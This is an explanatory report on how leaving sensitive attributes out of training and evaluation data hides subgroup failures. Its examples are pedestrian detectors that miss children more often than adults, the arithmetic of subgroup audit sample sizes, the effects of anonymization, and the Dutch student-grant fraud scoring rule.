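# Does Withholding Sensitive Attributes from Training Data Make Model Failures Harder to Find and Fix?

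## What it means to withhold an attribute, and how a failure can hide in an average

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, which benefit claims an agency investigates and when a car brakes for someone in the road. A training program adjusts a model's numerical settings until its predictions match the known outcomes of past examples. Many of these examples describe people, and developers often leave out race, sex, age, disability or origin. These are sensitive attributes, personal characteristics that law or custom protects from unfair treatment. Leaving them out seems to help with both privacy and fairness, because data that nobody holds cannot leak and a model that never receives a person's race cannot apply an explicit rule about race.

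A subgroup audit is the usual way to check whether a finished model works equally well for everyone. It reports the model's errors or decisions separately for each group, so the auditor needs the information that the developer left out. Whether the omission makes failures harder to find and fix depends a good deal on what the developer withheld and from whom.

### Why the information is so often missing

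One reason to withhold an attribute is privacy law. Data minimization is the principle that an organisation should collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its best-known wording is in Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), the European Union's main privacy law. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing.

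Whether information is excessive depends on its purpose. A lender does not need an applicant's ethnicity to judge whether she can repay, so the information is excessive for that purpose. But the lender does need it, or an estimate of it, to check whether it refuses creditworthy applicants of one ethnicity more often than others. The principle therefore does not forbid an audit, but whoever wants the extra data has to justify it, usually before there is any evidence of a problem.

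Some attributes carry further protection. Article 9, which also appears in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), allows organisations to process data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, among other attributes, only under certain conditions. These are called special category data, and they do not include age or sex.

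That legal distinction affects what companies can test. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it. Nearly all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data almost always had age and gender, and often used them to look for bias. Outside employment, health care and the occasional financial service, few had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias at all. One product manager at a social media company said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" The interviewees were recruited largely through professional networks and LinkedIn searches, so their answers can't be used to estimate how common these practices are across the industry. But they do suggest why the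 data is missing. Few interviewees thought the GDPR ruled out collecting it entirely, but their companies preferred to avoid the risk.

Anti-discrimination practice also favours withholding data, on the theory that a decision-maker who does not know an applicant's race cannot act on it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first severely restricted what lenders could ask about protected characteristics. In the same year, the Privacy Act limited what federal agencies could collect and share. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the following half-century as a large experiment in data minimization. In 2021 a presidential order told agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial and other groups equally. Of the 25 agencies whose plans the researchers could read, 21 named the lack of demographic data as an obstacle. None of ten large agencies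 that handle claims from the public systematically collected demographic data that it could link to programme performance.

The gaps in the data did not always protect people's dignity, either. Until the early 2020s, if applicants for food assistance left the question about race blank, officials filled it in based on how the applicants looked.

### Three things a developer can withhold

When a lender trains a model on 100,000 past loans, "withholding race" could mean any of three things, with quite different consequences.

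Withholding race could mean leaving it out of the model's inputs, the columns from which the model computes its prediction. This need not hide anything, because if somebody keeps each applicant's race in a separate file, an auditor can run the model, match its decisions to the file and count refusals by group. Race is then an evaluation label, which the evaluator uses to compare results and the model need not see. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) noted in *Fairness Through Awareness* that an evaluator can test a classifier against a standard of fairness that depends on data the classifier never receives.

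Failures are somewhat harder to fix when the attribute is not an input, because the model cannot apply a different cut-off to one group, or learn directly that the same symptom means one thing in women and another in men. Even so, the attribute can be used in training without being an input to the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examine a family of methods that do this to reduce differences between groups. Their title refers to a distinction from employment law. Treatment disparity means formally treating members of different groups differently, while impact disparity means that outcomes differ between groups, whether or not anyone intended it.

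"Withheld" could also mean that no evaluation label exists, because the lender never asked about race or deleted the answers. The lender's routine tests will then show only totals, which can hide a failure that affects one group. Complaints might still reveal the failure, and an investigator might estimate race from names and addresses. A developer who changes the model to fix the failure also cannot check whether the group's results improved. A partial label can be nearly as bad as none. Gupta and colleagues give the example of disaster grants from the US housing department, where only successful applicants supplied demographic information. The department could describe the people it helped but could not compare them with the people it turned down.

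The group's records may also be missing, perhaps because few of its members applied or because the lender dropped unusual records to protect privacy. The model then has few examples of the group to learn from and the auditor has few to count, so failures are harder to find and fix. Adding a column for race to the remaining data would do little good, even if every label were correct, so someone has to collect more records.

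In practice, engineers often remove the input and the label together. Deleting the race column from a database removes both, although the usual argument for deletion, that the model should not base decisions on race, applies only to the input.

### Why removing the column does not remove the group

Fairness through unawareness, the simplest fairness measure, keeps a sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs in the hope that the model will then not discriminate. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*, an entry in a catalogue of techniques, lists hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis as typical uses. The policy prevents explicit rules about the group, but the model can still discriminate through a proxy, a permitted variable, such as a postcode, that carries information about the withheld attribute.

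Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in one district, and a fraud-detection rule flags everybody who lives there. The rule flags 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a difference of 80 percentage points. Researchers call such a difference disparate impact when the rule does not mention the groups. A rule that openly flagged all of group A and nobody in group B would produce a difference of 100 points, so using the district as a proxy reproduces four-fifths of the effect of open discrimination.

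These percentages do not depend on the sizes of the groups, so a variable can produce a large disparity between groups even when it is a poor guide to an individual's group. Suppose group A makes up a tenth of a population of 1,000. Then 90 of its 100 members live in the district, and so do 90 of the 900 members of group B. Guessing the group of someone who lives in the district would be no better than a coin toss, yet the rule still flags 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

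Fraud might be more common in the district, so the 80-point difference does not prove that the rule is wrong. An auditor would want to know how many of the flagged people in each group had done nothing wrong, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Without that label, nobody can judge the disparity that the proxy still produces.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) showed in *Discrimination-aware data mining* that removing all the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. They derived a formal link between openly discriminatory rules and rules that look safe. For example, knowledge about who lives where can connect a rule about a neighbourhood to a rule about a group. This let them precisely define redlining, the practice of denying financial services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents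 are poor or people of color. They tested the approach on a German credit dataset. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, credit that paper and a 2010 one by Calders and Verwer with establishing that other variables encode group membership, but argue that withholding the attribute can sometimes reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy.

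Dwork and colleagues extended the point to data that people leave behind online. They listed "fairness through blindness" among the approaches that fail, because other data may repeat the information in the deleted field, which they called redundant encoding. For example, they wrote that deleting the fields on a Facebook profile for a user's sex and whether they are interested in men or women almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, since an informal study had predicted this from the stated preferences of his male friends. They added that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it is there.

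A developer can delete a postcode after noticing that it tracks race, but cannot delete a combination of forty shopping habits that nobody has noticed. Checking for such a combination requires a record of race to compare the habits with. The Alan Turing Institute's entry describes identifying every proxy as practically impossible, especially in data with many variables.

### Dropping columns and dropping rows

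Most discussion of withheld attributes concerns removing columns from a dataset, but data minimization can also remove people. *SoK*, a survey of data minimization in machine learning by Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), distinguishes vertical from horizontal minimization. Vertical minimization reduces what a dataset holds about each person, by leaving out an attribute, replacing an exact age with a range or adding noise. Horizontal minimization reduces the number of people in the dataset. *SoK* points out that this lowers the risk to the population as a whole but does nothing for the privacy of those who remain.

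A dataset is k-anonymous if each person in it shares the same combination of identifying details, such as age and postcode, with at least k − 1 others. To achieve this privacy standard, a publisher makes details less precise or deletes records that still stand out. Suppose k is 10 and a village has four residents over 90. The publisher must widen the age band or the area until the group has at least ten people, or delete all four records. Staab and colleagues note that suppressing small counts removes records that are rare and not necessarily sensitive, and that this may fall disproportionately on underrepresented groups.

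It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) anonymized three standard datasets to different degrees, trained models on them and compared the results by sex and by race. One measure was the gap between two groups in the share of positive cases the model correctly identifies, which equals the gap in their miss rates. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the gap between men and women rose from 0.2 without anonymization to nearly 0.8 at k = 100. (In the abstract, they describe a deterioration of up to "four orders of magnitude", but this is a factor of about four.) The gap between racial groups on the same data rose only slightly.

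All of this can't be attributed to deleted rows, because the researchers treated every attribute as potentially identifying and the procedure therefore blurred many columns too. When they held k at 10 and varied the share of records the procedure could delete from 10% to 50%, the gaps between groups narrowed in some cases and stayed level or widened in others. They still advise caution, because heavy deletion may remove minority records disproportionately. Their evidence that anonymization as a whole can harm groups is much stronger than their evidence that row deletion in particular does.

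However, there is reason to expect privacy filters to select rare records. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a defence that removes training examples to limit what a model reveals about its data. The paper reports a test on ColoredMNIST, which contains coloured images of handwritten digits, with a majority and a minority subgroup in each class. The filter removed minority examples more often, and the model became less useful for those subgroups. The effect weakened as the imbalance became milder.

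The same researchers then measured leakage without the defence by planting a test example in the training data and estimating how much the trained model revealed about its presence. The estimate was 1.145 for an example from a minority subgroup and 0.043 for one from a majority subgroup (zero means no detectable leakage). Models tend to memorise unusual examples, so any filter against memorisation will tend to remove them. Coloured digits are very different from records of real people, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the reasoning probably does.

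### How an average hides a failure

Suppose that a car's detection system misses 10% of adult pedestrians and 30% of children, and that children are 2% of the pedestrians in the test. The miss rate is the share of people actually present whom the system fails to detect. For everyone together it is

0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% = 9.8% + 0.6% = 10.4%.

If the system detected children as well as it detects adults, the overall miss rate would be 10.0%. Tripling the miss rate for children therefore raises the overall rate by only 0.4 percentage points. The increase equals a group's share of the population multiplied by the gap between its miss rate and everyone else's, here 2% of 20 points. Even a system that missed every child would have an overall miss rate of only 11.8%.

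An engineer who sees 10.4% on a report has no reason to suspect a problem without knowing that the figure should be 10.0%. Even then, the difference could be due to chance, because reducing the margin of error on the overall rate to 0.4 points takes a sample of more than 22,000 pedestrians.

Averages can also lead a team to choose the wrong version of a system. Imagine a new version that misses 9% of adults and 50% of children. Its overall miss rate is 9.8%, better than the old version's 10.4%, so a team that compares only the totals will pick it. If each pedestrian in the test had an age label, the team would see that the new version misses fewer adults but more children.

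### How many people an audit needs

The label is useful only if the test contains enough members of the group. A miss rate from a sample is an estimate, and its uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows. If the true rate is p and the sample contains n people, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting that distance equal to the margin d that the auditor will accept, and solving for n, gives

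n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For a miss rate of 30% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.03², or about 900 children. If children are 2% of pedestrians and the testers record passers-by at random, they need to record about 45,000 pedestrians to include 900 children. Smaller tests give the following margins.

| Pedestrians at random | Children among them | Margin around a 30% miss rate |
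|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | about 20 points |
| 5,000 | 100 | about 9 points |
| 10,000 | 200 | about 6 points |
| 45,000 | 900 | about 3 points |

With 20 children, the estimate could easily land anywhere between 10% and 50%. Even with a correct age label for every child, the auditor cannot say with confidence that the system treats children worse than adults. A hundred children are enough to show that something is wrong, since a range from 21% to 39% is well above the adults' 10%. Noticing a large gap takes fewer people than measuring it precisely, but noticing a small gap takes many. Because the margin d is squared in the formula, halving it takes four times as many people.

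The formula assumes that observations are independent, so it can understate the sample needed. A camera may record the same child in fifty successive frames, which give an auditor far less information than fifty different children would. Narrower groups require even larger samples. If one child in ten belongs to some further group of interest, a random sample of 45,000 pedestrians contains only about 90 of them, and matching the 3-point margin would take about 450,000 pedestrians. Testers can avoid most of this extra sampling by targeting the group they need, for instance by filming near schools until they have 900 children, but then somebody has to record which of the people on film are children.

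## Pedestrian detection: street images without labels for age or skin tone

The street images given to a pedestrian detector show roughly how old people are and the colour of their skin, so developers would have to alter the images to withhold those attributes. Large driving datasets usually lack the age and skin-tone labels needed to compare a detector's performance across groups. Their annotators drew a box around each pedestrian and marked it "person", which is enough to train a detector and calculate how many people it misses, but not to determine the age or skin tone of those people.

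Since 2019, several research teams have added the missing labels to these datasets and found that detectors miss children far more often than adults. They also reported gaps by skin tone, but the evidence for those gaps proved much weaker.

### What counts as a miss

A pedestrian detector takes an image and produces rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold and discards every box that scores below it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested a detector called ALFNet at several thresholds. It missed 7% of pedestrians when they kept every box and 61% when they kept only boxes that scored at least 0.75.

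To count misses, researchers compare the detector's boxes with those drawn by human annotators. They divide the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, and usually accept a detection if the result is at least 50%. Suppose an annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels farther right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000 in total, so the overlap is 60%. That counts as a detection under the usual rule but as a miss under a stricter 75% rule, even though the detector has found the person.

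Auditors can compare misses between groups in this way, but not false alarms, because a box around a lamp post has no age.

### Skin tone: looser boxes around darker-skinned people

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) conducted the first of these audits to look at skin tone, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They used BDD100K, which contains 100,000 driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They cropped each pedestrian from the images and asked three workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to classify the pedestrian's skin as lighter or darker. The dividing line was between types 3 and 4 of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict how easily skin burns.

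In the researchers' first attempt at labelling skin tone, even the same annotator gave different answers on different days when the pictures were small. They therefore kept only pedestrians whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 4,979 people in the training images, and at least two of the three workers agreed on a skin tone for 3,513 of them. The researchers themselves labelled the 487 people in the test images, 387 as lighter-skinned and 100 as darker-skinned.

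They then tested eight detectors trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs. They scored each one by average precision, where higher is better. This measure summarises the share of a detector's boxes that are correct as the user lowers the confidence threshold to find more people.

| Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.6 points |
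| 75% | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 points |
| Average of rules from 50% to 95% | 59.2% | 54.6% | 4.6 points |

At the usual 50% overlap threshold, the detectors found darker-skinned pedestrians about as reliably as lighter-skinned ones, but they drew looser boxes around them. A loose box could still matter because a car has to locate pedestrians accurately, but it is much less alarming than missing the person.

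Wilson and colleagues checked whether darker-skinned people appeared in harder scenes, either partly hidden in crowds or at night. When the researchers removed everyone who was partly hidden, the gap at 75% overlap grew slightly, to 12.5 points. The gap in daytime images was about the same as before. At night the detector did better on darker-skinned people, but the night-time test images included only 15 of them, too few for that reversal to mean much.

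The comparison includes only 100 darker-skinned people. The researchers calculated that the score for this group could be off by up to 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. They were somewhat reassured by seeing the same pattern in many models, but every model was tested on the same 100 people, so eight matching results are much weaker evidence than eight separate tests would be. The pattern also appeared in the larger set of training images, which is better evidence.

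### Children: a large gap that keeps turning up

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age and gender labels to test images from the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of photographs of people in streets and other urban places. A public benchmark already included the bounding boxes that 33 detection methods had produced for these images, so Brandão did not need to run any detectors. The only new data needed to find the age gap were the labels, which one person added for 589 pedestrians by ticking checkboxes.

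Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including the 24 most accurate. On average, the miss rate was about 4 percentage points higher for children than for adults, or 1.3 times as high. (The paper gives "0.04 percentage points", but it reports miss rates as fractions, so 0.04 means 4 percentage points.) Most methods also missed women slightly more often than men, but that difference was not statistically significant.

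About 40 of the 589 people were children. Brandão's significance test compared methods, so it shows that many methods performed poorly on the same 40 children, but not whether the result would have been the same with another 40.

The most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults, one of the widest relative gaps in the audit. But it found more of the children than the next-best method did, so a company that chose that one instead because of the gap would have made children less safe.

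Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger audit in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, testing eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets: CityPersons, BDD100K, and separate day and night sets from EuroCity Persons. Two annotators independently labelled the gender and age of each pedestrian who was tall and visible enough in the image, and a third person settled disagreements. This process produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels. For skin tone, they used 3,513 labels that Wilson and colleagues had collected.

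On average, the detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The labels covered 591 children, so the margin of error for a single detector's miss rate on children is about 4 points, too small for chance to explain the gap.

More accurate detectors did not have smaller gaps either. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, a gap of about 21 percentage points. PRNet, the least accurate, missed about 44% of adults and 61% of children, a gap of about 17 points.

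The overall gap between women and men was 1.19 points, but it was larger at night. In the first version of the paper, detectors missed 40% of women and 37% of men in night-time images, with almost no difference by day.

Some of the finer comparisons are less reliable. Li and colleagues report that the age gap grew from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night, but the night-only dataset contained 68 labelled children. With so few, the margin of error around their miss rate is about 11 points, so a 3-point change could easily be due to chance.

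They also suggest that rain may reduce bias, since three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors no longer showed a statistically significant age gap in wet weather. But the average gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3 points), and the gaps lost significance because the sample was smaller. Every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which is what 20 children would produce. An auditor who looked only at statistical significance would have wrongly concluded that rain helps.

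### A skin-tone gap that went away

On 23 August 2023, King's College London announced that the first version of this audit had found "major age and race biases", in a press release titled *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* repeated the figure of 7.5 percent for skin tone, and the OECD's incident database recorded the finding in an entry also dated 23 August, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023). The researchers later revised their results, and a software engineering journal published the paper in 2025 as *Bias behind the wheel*.

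| Difference in miss rate | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Children above adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Women above men | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |
| Darker-skinned above lighter-skinned | 7.52 points | −0.44 points |

In the revised version, detectors missed 30.15% of lighter-skinned people and 29.71% of darker-skinned people, so what little difference remained ran the other way.

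Two detectors accounted for almost all of the original gap. In the first version, YOLOX missed 8% of lighter-skinned and 39% of darker-skinned pedestrians, and RetinaNet missed 11% and 39%. The average gap for the other six detectors was about a quarter of a percentage point. The revised paper breaks the results down by image contrast, and at every contrast level YOLOX and RetinaNet missed fewer than 6% of darker-skinned pedestrians.

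The skin-tone labels were the same in both versions. Miss rates for children also stayed exactly the same for the four specialised pedestrian detectors, but changed for all four general-purpose detectors, which include YOLOX and RetinaNet. The researchers most likely reran the general-purpose models in a different way. The age finding did not depend on YOLOX and RetinaNet, because the gap in the first version would still have been about 17 points without them.

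The revised result doesn't prove that skin tone makes no difference. It relies on 789 darker-skinned people from a single dataset, and for one detector the margin of error is about 3.6 points in either direction. The datasets from European streets could not add to that number because they had no skin-tone labels and, as Li and colleagues note, less diverse pedestrians.

Findings like these also change as other researchers repeat them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe the 2019 audit as having found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. In the original tables, 2.8 points is the gap across all lighting conditions for a detector trained on BDD100K. At night, precision was higher for darker-skinned people.

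### Does size explain it?

Li and colleagues think detectors miss children mainly because children are small. The bounding boxes around children tended to be small, as did those around the pedestrians that detectors missed. Brandão suggests two further reasons. Children are rare in the training images, partly because they are at school during working hours, and they run, play and bend down more than adults do.

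The fairest way to compare detection of children and adults seems to depend on the purpose. A 1.2-metre child 20 metres from the camera looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres, so comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels means comparing nearby children with more distant adults. That would help an engineer who wants to know what to fix. For safety, it makes more sense to compare people at the same distance from the car, where the child takes up fewer pixels. Li and colleagues left out anyone shorter than 50 pixels, which excludes children at distances where adults are still included, so their figure may well understate the gap at equal distance.

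Khoshkdahan and colleagues did control for height, but they studied posture and had no age labels. Their dataset covers 31 European cities and records the positions of 17 points on the body, such as knees and elbows, for 194,909 pedestrians. A program used these positions to work out whether each person's legs were together and elbows straight. The dataset already recorded which way people were facing. The sample could be so large partly because nobody had to guess at anyone's identity.

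The researchers kept detection boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25 and averaged the results over eight detectors. The miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with bent or open legs. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, than for people seen from behind. Hiding a lower-body joint, such as a knee or ankle, raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 4.7 points for hiding a part of the head.

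They then repeated the analysis with only the pedestrians taller than 110 pixels. Every gap stayed in the same direction, and the average gaps for posture and orientation changed by less than 1.5 points. Size therefore does not explain why detectors miss people in certain postures. It might still explain much of the gap for children, but testing that would require repeating the analysis on a dataset with age labels.

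### Wheelchair users are barely in the data

Datasets often lack records of people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a Polytechnique Montréal dataset of people with mobility aids, notes that the main driving datasets don't distinguish pedestrians who use such aids from those who don't. Its researchers knew of no other public dataset that showed people using a variety of aids in real outdoor conditions and supported both detection and tracking.

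The images in the older collections were mostly taken indoors. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one collection with more than 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all from hospitals and similar settings. A hospital corridor has no parked cars, rain or headlights, so good results there would be weak evidence that a detector works on a street.

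Some driving datasets include wheelchairs but label them only as part of a broader class. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), a large European driving dataset, groups them with bicycles and motorcycles as "vulnerable vehicles". A detector could miss most wheelchair users and still score well on that class.

The newest work trains models to identify types of wheelchair, not to find people in traffic. For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 images labeled for wheelchair type, whether someone is sitting in the chair, lighting and how much of the chair is hidden. They want automated vehicles to accommodate different chairs. Their models did well on clean images but worse under strong blur.

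There is therefore no figure for wheelchair users comparable to the 20 points for children. Detectors may miss wheelchair users more often, because they depend heavily on the lower body and a wheelchair changes or hides the outline of the legs, but this is a guess based on results for people who were standing or walking. Li and colleagues say that disability is hard to identify consistently from a car's camera. This is true of many disabilities, but a wheelchair is probably easier to recognise in a street image than a teenager's age.

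### Labels are guesses, and blurred faces make guessing harder

Annotators guessed the demographic labels from the pedestrians' appearance, without asking them their age or how they would describe themselves. Li and colleagues report that their two annotators agreed closely, with scores between 0.80 and 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both annotators could still be wrong, for instance if each mistook a short adult for a child. Brandão worked alone and acknowledged that annotators cannot observe gender.

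Annotators also skip people they can't judge. In the skin-tone audit, 29% of the large pictures of people in the training images never received an agreed label. If those people were in shadow or turned away from the camera, they were probably also harder for a detector to find, so the audit would have left out some of the cases that matter most.

Software may take over some of this work. *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta Data Generation in AD Datasets* (2023) tests whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, can supply missing labels for driving and railway images. This would be far cheaper than paying annotators, but CLIP might make more mistakes about some groups than others, so someone would still need to check a sample by hand.

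Companies that film public streets often blur faces for privacy before they share the images. This seems to make detectors only slightly less accurate, if at all. *Zenseact Open Dataset* describes training two detectors on original images, on blurred images and on images with artificial replacement faces, then testing all of them on the originals. There was no statistically significant loss in detecting pedestrians or vehicles. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023) likewise found that altering faces made little or no difference to how well models traced the outlines of objects in two driving datasets, but that obscuring whole bodies made them much worse at it.

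However, *LDFA* (2023), which proposes a way of generating realistic replacement faces, warns that a model trained on blurred faces learns that people have blurred faces and may then do worse on real ones. That could be true for close-up photographs, but it may matter less in driving images, where faces are usually tiny. An overall result could still hide a drop in performance for one group, and checking for this would again require group labels.

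Blurring probably does more harm to the evaluator. An annotator can still judge height and build, but loses the best clues to age and skin tone. Artificial faces could be worse, since a replacement might look older or lighter-skinned than the real person and nobody would know. Labels could be added before blurring, but someone would have to look through the unblurred images, and the company would end up with a new record of sensitive attributes. Wheelchairs are an exception, since Ahmed and colleagues blurred every face in their images and could still label the chairs.

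Anonymisation tools also miss some of what they should hide. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, a 2026 comparison of such tools, found that EgoBlur missed many objects at its default confidence threshold of 0.9, so the researchers also ran it at 0.5. If a tool misses some groups' faces more often than others', people in those groups get less privacy, and discovering this also requires a subgroup audit.

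### From research detectors to cars on the road

All the detectors in these audits are research models that process single camera images, while driverless cars usually combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Jie Zhang, who worked on the audit with Li, told reporters that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" their detectors have the same problems, according to Government Technology. That's a reasonable suspicion, but outsiders can't check it because, as Zhang also pointed out, manufacturers don't release the details of their software.

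Brandão also raises the difference that a moving car gets several chances to see the same person. Suppose a detector misses 44% of children and 24% of adults in each image, and that the misses are independent. Over three images, it would miss 8.5% of children and 1.4% of adults every time. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 7, but children would go from about twice as likely to be missed as adults to six times as likely. Real misses are not independent, because whatever hides a person in one image usually hides them in the next, so both percentages would be higher.

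Evidence from cars in service is scarce. Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which obtained internal documents from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. According to the documents, Cruise knew that its cars had trouble detecting children but could not estimate the risk because the cars had encountered too few of them.

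The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* also reports that in one test a car recognised a child-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 miles per hour. An audit that measured only detection would have counted this test as a success.

### What the labels have helped to repair

Wilson and colleagues went beyond measuring the gap and tried to reduce it. A training program works by lowering the loss, a number that adds up the model's errors over all the training examples. Each example normally counts equally. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people, so errors on lighter-skinned people could have up to 3.5 times as much influence. The researchers multiplied the loss for each darker-skinned person by a weight, α. In simplified form,

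total loss = loss on lighter-skinned people + α × loss on darker-skinned people + loss on everything else.

Once trained, the detector does not need the skin-tone labels. With α = 3, average precision at 75% overlap rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, which narrowed the gap only from 6.3 points to 5.1. Weights of 5 and 10 did no better. The scores for darker-skinned people also varied by about 3 points between training runs, so this is weak evidence for even a partial fix.

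Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector, on pedestrian images from CityPersons. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, its overall miss rate fell from 62% to 57%. The gap for people with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, and the gap for people with straight elbows fell from 7.7 to 4.3. However, the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. A team without orientation labels would have seen the improvements but not this wider gap.

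The detection gap is largest and best supported for children, but the proposed repairs are still untested. Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images before the detector processes them, and adding altered copies of images of children to the training data. Brandão would like datasets to include more children, but notes that street images of recognisable people raise privacy problems and that some countries may specifically restrict photographing children. Changing the algorithm may therefore be easier than changing the data, although checking whether the change worked would still require images of children with age labels.

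## Welfare fraud checks in the Netherlands and Britain: auditing with no records or partial records

Researchers who wanted to know whether detectors miss children could go back and label the street images. But if an agency never asked where a student's parents were born, an auditor can't work it out from the grant application and has to get that information elsewhere to compare groups.

The Dutch student finance agency had no records of its students' origins. It took journalists, two inquiries and the national statistics office to measure a disparity in its fraud checks that had gone unnoticed for about ten years. The British benefits department asks claimants about ethnicity and other characteristics, but too few of the people flagged by its fraud model answer for the department to use the data.

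### A rule with three inputs

The Netherlands pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the agency that pays the grant, DUO, used a score from 0 to 180 to help decide whom to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

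The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points ranged from 5 for students aged 25 or older who lived more than 50 kilometres from their parents to 120 for students aged 18 or younger who had the same postcode as their parents. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some students over 20, depending partly on how long they had lived away from home.

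Three students aged 21 who live 3 kilometres from their parents each start with 65 points. If no other adjustment applies, education level raises the score to 78 for the student at the lowest vocational level, leaves it at 65 for the one in higher professional education and lowers it to 52 for the one at university. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk, so the rule flagged the vocational and higher professional students but not the university student.

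A DUO employee then went through the students in each region in order of score and chose by hand whom to check, following written instructions. The check could lead to a home visit, after which DUO could withdraw the grant and impose a fine.

The rule did not use origin as an input, and DUO had no data on origin with which to evaluate the rule. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* attributes this to the GDPR. The GDPR can't be the whole explanation, because it took effect in 2018, six years after DUO began using the rule.

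### How the disparity came to light

The first clue came in June 2023, when journalists reported that more than 95% of the students who appealed against DUO's decisions had a migration background. This was a good reason to investigate, but it did not measure the disparity, because students choose whether to appeal. A group could make up most of the appeals because DUO accused its members more often, because it accused them wrongly more often, or because they were more willing to appeal.

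Within weeks the education minister announced two inquiries. The accounting firm PwC carried out one for the ministry, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, carried out the other for DUO. Neither had data on individual students' origins. PwC used migration statistics for postcodes instead, and could conclude only that it was not certain that DUO had treated like cases alike. Algorithm Audit's first report compared types of education, ages and distances. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, the evidence until then rested on surnames and assessments.

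Both reports reached parliament on 1 March 2024. The minister and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination the same day, before anyone had counted the students by origin.

DUO sent Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, lists of students with their citizen service numbers and what had happened to each of them. The office matched the lists to its records of where the students and their parents were born, and in May it sent back totals for 1,401 groups of students. It had rounded the totals to the nearest ten and left out very small groups. DUO and its auditors could therefore compare groups without learning the origin of any individual student.

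Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that 22% of the 248,650 students with the grant in 2014 had a non-European migration background. This means that they or at least one of their parents were born outside Europe.

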